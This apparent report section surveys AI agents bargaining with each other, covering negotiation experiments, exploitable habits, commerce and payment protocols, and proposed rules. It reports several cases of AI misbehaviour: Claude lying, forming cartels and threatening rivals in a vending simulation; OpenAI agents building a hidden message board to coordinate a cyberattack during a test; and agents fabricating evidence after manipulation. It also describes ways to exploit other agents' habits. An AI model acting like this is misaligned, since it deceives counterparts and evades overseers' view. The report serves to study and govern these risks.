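Project Deal measured general bargaining ability using two Anthropic models, so it did not test exploitation between developers. Opus may have done better because it would do better against almost anyone. The experiment could not show whether Opus had learned how Haiku responds and changed its offers accordingly. The participants were also colleagues trading household items, and at least one asked for an agent that would seem nice.

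### When models from different developers meet

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain with one another in every combination over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

To estimate what a weak agent costs its owner, the researchers used 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with a copy of itself. When GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen2.5 models acted as the seller instead, it received 9.5% less on average. GPT-3.5 did worst, receiving 14.13% less. When a weak model acted as the buyer instead, it paid about 2% more.

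These percentages refer to the sale price. The seller's costs stay the same, so profit falls by a larger percentage. On an item that sells for $100 and costs $80 wholesale, a 9.5% price cut removes almost half the profit. Real estate also counts most in the figures, because they compare average payments in dollars. All three weak models are now several generations old.

Liang and Xu tested newer models in a supply-chain negotiation. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make and retailed for 60, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The study covered 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In 1,440 of them, the three developers' top models negotiated with one another. The table shows the buyer's share of the total profit, as a percentage. Where a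 model is paired with itself, two copies negotiated.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller against every buyer. Against a Gemini buyer, it kept only 21% of the profit, while GPT-5.2 kept 45.7%. Yet Qwen3-Max was the most successful buyer against every seller. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairings. However, Gemini's average as a buyer includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max's average doesn't, because a model in a mixed pairing never trades with itself.

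The table also shows no sign that any model exploited a weakness peculiar to another. If one had, its result against that opponent would stand out from the rest. Instead, giving each model one fixed score as a buyer and another as a seller reproduces every figure in the table to within three percentage points. The models differed in how they bargained in each role, but each seems to have bargained in much the same way with every opponent.

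Differences between models from the same developer mattered about as much. On average, the seller earned $931 when GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and $680 when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2. The oldest model from each developer agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the top models never did so when bargaining with copies of themselves. Most of these contracts involved GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that do not reason at length before answering.

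Information about the cost of delay mattered more than the choice of model. In the mixed pairings, the buyer's share rose from 46.1% when delay was costly for the buyer to 80.6% when it was costly for the seller. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. The two results are compatible because both agents in the supply-chain study knew each side's cost of waiting, which gave one of them a reason to settle, while a tough tone does not change what either side stands to lose.

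Two larger simulations compare developers' models but don't measure how much one model takes from another. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers searched for restaurants or contractors among up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customers benefited only if the purchase included everything they had asked for. The researchers ran the market with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba and reported each model's results separately.

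When the customers' agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. The agents chose worse when they received more search results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These losses result from weaknesses in the customers' own agents, regardless of who built the agents on the other side.

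*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AgenticPay benchmark, which has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The agents negotiate several terms at once, such as the rent and the length of a lease. Each of five models played both buyer and seller, so the benchmark shows which role suits a model but not how much it would lose to a competitor's model. Out of 100 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.6 as a buyer and 37.8 as a seller, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 30.7 and 34.6. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 23.1 as a buyer and 30.8 as a seller. The Qwen models in the supply-chain study had favored the buyer, but this one did better as a seller, so Alibaba's models do not all give way when selling.

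### Habits that a counterpart could target

Some habits are so common that a counterpart could profit from them without knowing which model it faced. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A business could exploit this by sending every customer an acceptable but expensive proposal before its competitors could answer. This would fail against an agent that collected several offers before choosing. A marketplace could also prevent it by holding all proposals for a minute and delivering them together, as a batch auction would on a stock exchange.

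Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, also had agents negotiate the purchase of a car. The final price depended heavily on the first price either side mentioned and only weakly on how much the two sides cared about price. An agent could exploit this by opening with an extreme figure, like the program that offered $30 for a $100 machine part. In the supply-chain study, Gemini 3 Pro similarly claimed between 82% and 92% of the profit in its first offers, while GPT-5.2 reasoned more often about fair splits and covering costs.

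Many of the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Suppose an item has a list price of $1,000 and the buyer reveals a budget of $1,200. The seller then quotes $1,150, and the buyer accepts because the price is within its budget. Some of the older models accepted prices above the list price in this way, but the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini did not.

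Even these stronger models showed a milder form of the problem. On average across the models, buyers won smaller discounts when they had more to spend, and the discount at the highest budget was nearly nine percentage points smaller than at the lowest. Once the price fell below the budget, the agents tended to settle. A user can reduce this risk by giving the agent a limit below the true one, but will lose some deals as a result.

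Other habits vary by developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found consistent "strategic personalities" that reflected who had trained them. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1 "downgraded" after more than 70% of their losses. Downgrading usually means switching to the move that the player's last move would have beaten, for example from rock to scissors. An opponent whose paper had just beaten such a model's rock could therefore play rock next and win more than 70% of the time, compared with a third of the time against random play. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 tended to downgrade even after winning, so the best reply depends on the opponent's model family.

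Some attempts to exploit a model fail. In a small test, Liu and colleagues had a scripted buyer offer the full asking price while adding an extreme clause to the contract, such as a rent frozen for life. Sellers running on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B consistently found the clause and refused it. Hidden instructions that take control of the other side's agent are a separate threat, closer to hacking.

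### What agents do with information about the other side

An agent that knows what its counterpart wants should be able to get a better deal. Cosentino and colleagues tested this with agents acting as car buyers and sellers. They negotiated ten terms, including the price, color, warranty and delivery date, and the two sides had different priorities. In some negotiations, one agent received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A seller that knows the buyer badly wants a luxury interior, for example, can offer it in return for a higher price.

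The researchers scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. When only the buyer had it, the buyer's score rose by just 0.016. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but a skilled negotiator should have gained from having the list, and the seller showed no sign of a gain.

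The agents had understood the information, since their written reasoning described the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers then gave buyers what the buyers wanted without asking for enough in return. The researchers tried to correct this by making each agent name something to concede and something to demand before every offer. Agreements became no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

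The main experiment ran every agent on the same model, Qwen3-235B, although the researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. The list also covered only what the other side wanted and left out how it behaved. A seller told that "this buyer accepts the third offer" would have had a much simpler problem than one given the buyer's ten priorities.

Models do better with that simpler kind of information. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested them against opponents that followed fixed programs. In five games that the researchers could solve exactly, it scored play on a scale from 0, the worst response to the opponent's program, to 1, the best. Frontier models' scores dropped to 0.81 and 0.71 when the program was hidden. Disclosing a policy therefore made it easier to exploit. The study did not test whether a model could work out a hidden program through repeated play.

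Telling a model who its opponents are can also change how it plays. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) tested 28 models on a game in which the winner is whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, everyone guesses zero. Many of the models guessed about 20 when told they were playing against people and zero when told their opponents were AI systems. They were responding to the prompt's description of their opponents, so an opponent that lied about being human could change how they played.

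### Adapting to a counterpart over repeated meetings

Simple repeated games provide the best evidence that language models can learn an opponent's pattern. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used an automated search to find short programs that reproduce how people and models play rock-paper-scissors. They concluded that frontier models can play with more strategic depth than people. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against 240 well-known strategies. The models detected an opponent's change of strategy within a few rounds and adjusted their play.

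But the same study found that models were worse than people at adapting when the conditions of the game changed. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* found that models trained to reason did well when a game had a clear solution but fell behind when success depended on reading the opponent. Differences between generations of models may partly explain why the findings conflict.

The type of game probably matters too. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that can predict its opponent's next move knows at once how to beat it, but in a negotiation over ten terms, the player must also decide what to ask for in return and when. Models that can predict an opponent's moves may still fail at these decisions, which would explain why the results from simple games differ from those of the car negotiations.

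Extra software can help an agent use what it has learned about its counterpart. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), the agent drafts several possible messages, simulates the counterpart's reply to each from the record of earlier rounds, and sends the message with the best simulated result. This worked better in repeated negotiations than the other methods tested. Merely giving a model more time to think sometimes made it do worse than an ordinary agent. The two sides' combined gains were highest when both used the method, so learning about a counterpart does not necessarily harm it.

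*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) followed an agent over a longer series of meetings. In its simulation, six fictional countries negotiated tariffs and shares of one another's trade. The agent controlled three countries, and an unchanging opponent controlled the other three. After each simulated five-year period, the agent recorded which agreements had worked and updated a profile of how trustworthy, predictable and willing to concede each counterpart was. The underlying model's weights stayed the same.

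Over 20 of these periods, the agent's average score for the health of its economies rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that erased its notes after each period started at 58.4 and reached only 65.2. Keeping the notes helped, but they covered much more than the opponent. The agent also learned from them which deals its trading partners could deliver and which products were worth negotiating over.

The improvement does not measure exploitation, because Kong and colleagues did not report what the opponent lost, and both sides could gain from better trade. Every agent that used a language model ran on GPT-4o-mini. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can improve against the same opponent without retraining, but not that it can find and exploit a weakness in another developer's model.

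To exploit a habit specific to one model family, an agent must first know that it is dealing with that family. Identifying the family looks feasible. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had recognizable "fingerprints" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and agent payment and messaging protocols could make it easier to find out who built an agent. But no agent in these experiments identified its counterpart's model from behavior alone and then earned more as a result.

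A convincing test would have an agent negotiate many times with unlabeled models from several developers and compare its profits with those of a copy that kept no memory of earlier negotiations. It would also record how much each counterpart lost. If the agent had learned to exploit one particular model, its advantage over the copy should shrink when a different model replaced that one.

A company that wants to exploit a rival's agent can rent the model it thinks the rival uses and search for weaknesses privately, as in *Profit is the Red Team*, instead of waiting for its own agent to learn during real deals. However, the rival's own instructions and tools may make its agent behave differently.

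## Protocols and rules for AI agents from different developers, 2024 to 2026

Before two companies' agents can bargain, they need a shared way to find each other, exchange messages and pay. Since late 2024, AI developers, payment companies and retailers have published several protocols for this. The protocols mainly stop agents from spending money without permission or posing as someone else. The most prominent ones set no limits on how an agent bargains, so an agent can follow all of them and still exploit its counterpart.

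### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy an office chair for no more than $500. A merchant's agent has a suitable chair and would accept $300 for it. The shopping agent always opens at $300 and then splits the difference with the merchant's first price, so a first price of $400 leads to a sale at $350. The merchant's agent has learned this from earlier sales, so it asks for $700 and sells the chair for $500.

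The shopping agent might look up chairs through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common way to connect language models to outside tools and data. The merchant runs a program that lists the available functions, such as a catalog search, and the inputs each one accepts. The agent calls a function and gets the result in a standard format. MCP doesn't restrict the price in that result, so the merchant can return $700 or $400.

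*Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, is a protocol for communication between agents. An agent that offers a service publishes a card with its name, skills, web address and login requirements. Other agents can then message it about a task and follow its progress. Agents can keep their reasoning and tools private, which makes it easier for competitors to connect. A2A delivers the offers of $300 and $700 without limiting either. The card can also name the company behind an agent, which helps other agents guess how it will behave.

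Two competing protocols handle the parts specific to shopping. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the *Agentic Commerce Protocol* in September 2025, and Google announced the *Universal Commerce Protocol* (UCP) with Shopify and several large retailers in January 2026. Both standardize how an agent requests product information and places an order. According to UCP's documentation, the merchant can sign its final terms, and the buyer's signed consent then also covers the merchant's signature. This prevents either side from secretly changing the price later. But merchants set their own prices under both protocols, so an order for the chair at $500 is valid.

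Google's *Agent Payments Protocol* (AP2) deals with proof of the user's consent. It records the consent in signed documents called "mandates", which have nothing to do with legal mandates. One covers what the agent may buy, and the other covers how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can use them to buy something while the user is away:

1. The user reviews the limits, including the $500 budget, on a screen that no language model controls, and approves both documents.
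2. The agent and the merchant put together an order. AP2's *Flow Examples* cover all the bargaining in one line, in which the agent "communicates with the Merchant and assembles a cart". The merchant signs the order at $500.
3. The agent signs final versions of both documents. Each contains a code calculated from the order, which would no longer match if anyone altered the order.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment document against the user's limits and releases a credential for this purchase.
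5. The merchant checks the purchase document, and its payment processor checks that the credential fits the order. Both return signed receipts.

AP2's designers treat any agent based on a language model as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must do all the checking. Nobody can use persuasion to get an order for $600 accepted, but the order for $500 passes every check.

Under AP2, users can also set a price range, a list of allowed sellers and conditions for repeat purchases. A limit of $350 would have defeated the merchant's tactic, but the user would have needed to know that $350 was a reasonable price.

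AP2 normally hides the budget from the merchant, which matters because language models have lost money in bargaining tests by revealing theirs. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant receives the purchase document, while the payment document goes to the companies that handle the payment. But one company can fill several roles. A merchant that also holds the user's payment details would receive the $500 limit, and its agent could use it in the next negotiation unless the company kept the two businesses separate.

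The signed records are little help to a user who later decides that $500 was too much, because they prove that the user agreed to pay up to that amount. They also leave out the earlier offers, so they would not reveal a pattern of $700 opening offers. AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep the records or how they should settle disputes.

Mastercard developed *Verifiable Intent* with Google to give banks, card networks and merchants evidence of what a user authorized, while showing each only the details it needs. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, from October 2025, adds a signature to an agent's web requests so merchants can tell approved shopping agents from other automated traffic. Neither system restricts what the agents offer each other.

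OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment service, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves them with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The chair's buyer could therefore reject the final price, though people in Anthropic's office marketplace did not notice when a weaker agent cost them money. Buyers may also stop reviewing each purchase, since OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy within preset limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

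Advertising has separate protocols. A group of companies including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic launched the *Ad Context Protocol* in October 2025. It lets an advertiser's agent describe a campaign, receive offers of ad space, place an order and collect reports. The next month, IAB Tech Lab, the industry's standards body, published a framework for running one company's agents inside another's bidding system. These protocols make offers easier to send, but they don't prevent a publisher's agent from opening at $40 per thousand views because the advertiser's agent always meets it halfway.

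| Protocol | Who controls it | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, since December 2025 | How agents find and call tools | Which tools an agent calls and how it uses the results |
| A2A | Linux Foundation, since June 2025 | Agent descriptions, message format, task status | What agents offer or claim in their messages |
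| UCP | Google and its retail partners | Product, cart and checkout requests | Prices and how the agents reach them |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Product data, checkout, transfer of payment details | Prices and how the agents reach them |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | FIDO Alliance, since April 2026 | Proof of consent, spending limits, receipts | All bargaining before the final order |
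| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The agent's identity on a merchant's website | What the agent does once the merchant lets it in |
| Ad Context Protocol | AgenticAdvertising.org, an industry group | Campaign requests, orders, reports | Prices and what agents learn from past deals |

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. PPC Land reported in April 2026 that the alliance was setting up two working groups to write standards for agents, one on authentication and one on payments.

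### How much companies use the protocols

MCP is the most established of these protocols. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted it in 2025, and by that December it had more than 10,000 public servers. More than 100 companies had endorsed A2A by mid-2025, but endorsing a protocol does not mean using it much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, drew on interviews with companies in several industries. It found no organization that had yet deliberately connected agents from different parts of its business through explicit protocols. Most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow jobs, such as answering customers' questions.

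Agents rarely buy things by themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT through the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* reports that OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026. The day before, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the first version was not flexible enough.

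The protocol survived as a way to supply product information. The Keyword names seven large retailers that use it this way, including Target and Best Buy. Shoppers complete their purchases on the retailers' own sites. AP2 was still in "early pilots" in July 2026, with no upward trend, according to Lumar's *AP2*. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several payment protocols in *SoK* and considered one from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo the most mature. It lets agents pay for online services as they use them.

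Some retailers do not want outside agents. Amazon blocks them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Shopping agents also make many mistakes. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion.

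On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to choose products, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Most of those orders were probably at fixed prices, with no bargaining. Regulators therefore still have time to write rules, but little real trading to learn from.

### Proposals for rules on conduct

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes *federated governance*, in which several organizations put their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Members might be required to test their agents or disclose information about them. They could also share systems for identity, reputation, monitoring and dispute resolution. The paper sets out options for organizations and governments but does not recommend a policy.

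**Testing against other developers' agents.** Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva argue in an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that no framework requires or even enables AI companies to test their agents against one another's. They propose secure, neutral test environments that contain models from several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models in 2025, but they mainly studied how each model behaved alone.

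*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, found almost no tests with several agents in the documents that companies publish with new models. The only ones it found were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between vending businesses, and some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5.

A test for the shopping agent could have a search program play the merchant and report the highest price it obtained. Within a few sales, the program would find that the agent splits the difference. Experience with Go programs suggests that the developer's fix might leave other weaknesses, so one test before release would not be enough.

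Training an agent to resist exploitation can also make it treat others worse. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training against hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. The result does not show which kind of training was responsible, but it suggests that tests should measure how an agent treats its counterparts as well as how much it loses to them.

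**Identities and reputations.** If the merchant's agent had a permanent identity, buyers could warn one another about its $700 opening offers. The merchant could then register new agents, or create many that praise one another (a *Sybil attack*). The Australian report suggests linking every agent to the person or company behind it and limiting each person to one basic credential.

Real identities do not prevent false accusations. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents voted on one another's posts. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting that another had behaved suspiciously. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents made up evidence. In another test, three fake auditors vouched for one another, and many agents gave them private information.

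Ratings based on signed receipts would be harder to fake than votes, but AP2's receipts leave out the offers that reveal exploitation. A detailed public history is also risky because anyone could use it to learn an agent's habits, as people can already do with trading bots on Ethereum.

In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. That month its cybersecurity center proposed a project on how organizations should identify agents and control what they may do. NIST's standards are voluntary, and these plans dealt with security rather than bargaining. The plans could help a buyer confirm who runs the merchant's agent, but would not stop that agent from asking for $700.

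**Sharing reports of incidents.** Anderson's review draws lessons from three incidents that became public because the organizations involved disclosed them. In one, OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board and used it to coordinate a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In each incident the agents came from a single developer and the main danger was hacking, so none shows one company's agent exploiting the habits of another company's agent.

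Bargaining losses would be harder to report, because the people who lose money may not realize it. A public report that a certain agent always splits the difference would also show other merchants how to exploit it. The developer would need a private warning and time to fix the agent before publication, as is common with software security flaws.

**Limits on probing.** MCP's specification requires servers to limit how often agents call their tools, but each server chooses its own limit. Suppose it takes 20 price quotes to learn an agent's habit, and a marketplace allows each agent two quotes a day. One agent would need ten days, but a company with ten agents could do it in one. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the whole company, though it would also slow down honest customers comparing prices.

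Limits on how many actions agents can take can at least contain damage. In one of Microsoft's tests, a malicious message circulated among six agents for over 12 minutes and stopped only when they reached those limits.

**Neutral mediators.** The shopping agent could secretly tell a mediator the most it would pay, and the merchant's agent the least it would accept. If the two limits allowed a sale, the mediator would set the price halfway between them. With a buyer's limit of $500 and a merchant's limit of $300, the chair would sell for $400. If the merchant's agent claimed to need $700, there would be no sale, so an extreme demand would no longer raise the price.

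But a merchant that sells at $400 after reporting $300 can calculate that the buyer's limit was $500. Next time it could report $499 and sell for $499.50. A mediator could avoid this by choosing the price without looking at either limit, for example from recent sales of similar chairs, and letting each side accept or refuse. Neither agent could then gain by lying, but a price of $550 or $280 would prevent a sale that could have benefited both.

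Better software cannot remove this difficulty entirely. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when the buyer's and seller's price limits are private, and either could be the higher one, no voluntary scheme can complete every sale that would benefit both sides without outside money.

Some blockchain marketplaces already use mediators for a different purpose. Mao and colleagues describe a protocol from the Virtuals platform that holds the buyer's payment while an "evaluator" agent checks whether the seller has delivered what it promised. The evaluator does not judge whether the price is reasonable, and an attacker who took control of it could approve worthless goods.

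### What current law requires

Neither US federal law nor EU law requires AI agents to use a particular protocol, and ordinary contract law generally lets them bargain hard. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. So the user would normally have to pay $500 for the chair.

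If the merchant's agent falsely said that another buyer had offered $480, the user might have a claim for misrepresentation, whereas an opening price of $700 is not a false statement. A company cannot easily escape responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed.

Disclosure laws mostly protect people. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. California prohibits companies from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Neither law clearly requires one agent to identify itself to another.

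Payment laws protect cardholders from purchases they did not authorize. In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized credit card charges, but a $500 purchase by an agent within a limit the cardholder signed would probably count as authorized. European rules generally require a customer to approve an online payment for a specific amount and payee, which makes it harder to let an agent choose the amount and payee later.

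The courts are still deciding when a website can exclude an agent that a customer has chosen. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had entered customers' accounts while disguised as an ordinary browser. A judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court put it on hold. If a website can exclude agents, it can also require the agents it admits to act fairly, though it would have little reason to protect buyers from its own sales agents.

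### Whether governments should mandate agent protocols

Supporters of common protocols worry most about incompatible systems. AP2's documentation warns that without a shared standard, an agent might work with only some merchants, small businesses would have to pay for several connections, and banks would miss signs of fraud. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, adds that companies would define consent differently. These are arguments for a voluntary open standard, and neither source asks governments to require one.

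The SIPRI essay argues for faster official action but does not call for a mandatory protocol either. It says that adding safeguards after a technology has spread is often expensive, and that separate efforts by different groups will not work.

The strongest reason for a mandate is that companies that profit from exploitation will not volunteer to stop. The merchant earns $150 more per chair by opening at $700 instead of $400, so it has no reason to join a scheme that would reveal this. A competitor that joined would give up the same profit, so, as with car-to-car radios, nobody has much reason to go first. A voluntary code would therefore attract mainly the merchants that needed it least.

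Opponents reply that a mandate would give too much power to whoever wrote the standard. Google, which created AP2 and helped create UCP, also sells advertising, payment services and AI agents. OpenAI and Stripe have similar interests in their own protocol. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents the transfer as a way to keep AP2 independent of any platform. This answers part of the objection, but large companies can still send more engineers to the working groups than a small retailer can.

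A mandatory protocol could also spread a single flaw to every company, much as one mistake left most of Ethereum's relays open to the same attack. A government could reduce this risk by requiring a common message format while letting companies write their own software, but a mistake in the format would still affect everyone.

Another objection is that common protocols could make collusion easier. If every seller's agent published its offers in the same format, buyers could spot the $700 openings, but competing sellers could also follow one another's prices more closely. However, according to the Australian report, standard messages also leave agents less room to make secret agreements in ordinary language. Giving only an auditor access to the offers would preserve much of the benefit for buyers without helping sellers coordinate.

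The last major objection is that it is too early to choose a protocol. OpenAI soon withdrew Instant Checkout, AP2 is only at version 0.2, and American regulators eventually abandoned the type of car radio they had first proposed to require.

This is a good argument against requiring any current protocol by name, but it is weaker against a law that specifies only a result. A law could require any business that bargains through an agent to identify itself and keep a record of every offer for a year. An investigator could use those records to see whether the merchant asked everyone for $700 or only the customers whose agents split the difference. Companies could comply through AP2, a competing protocol or their own software. The cost would be modest for a large retailer and higher for a small one, and the records would need protection because they would reveal customers' budgets and habits.
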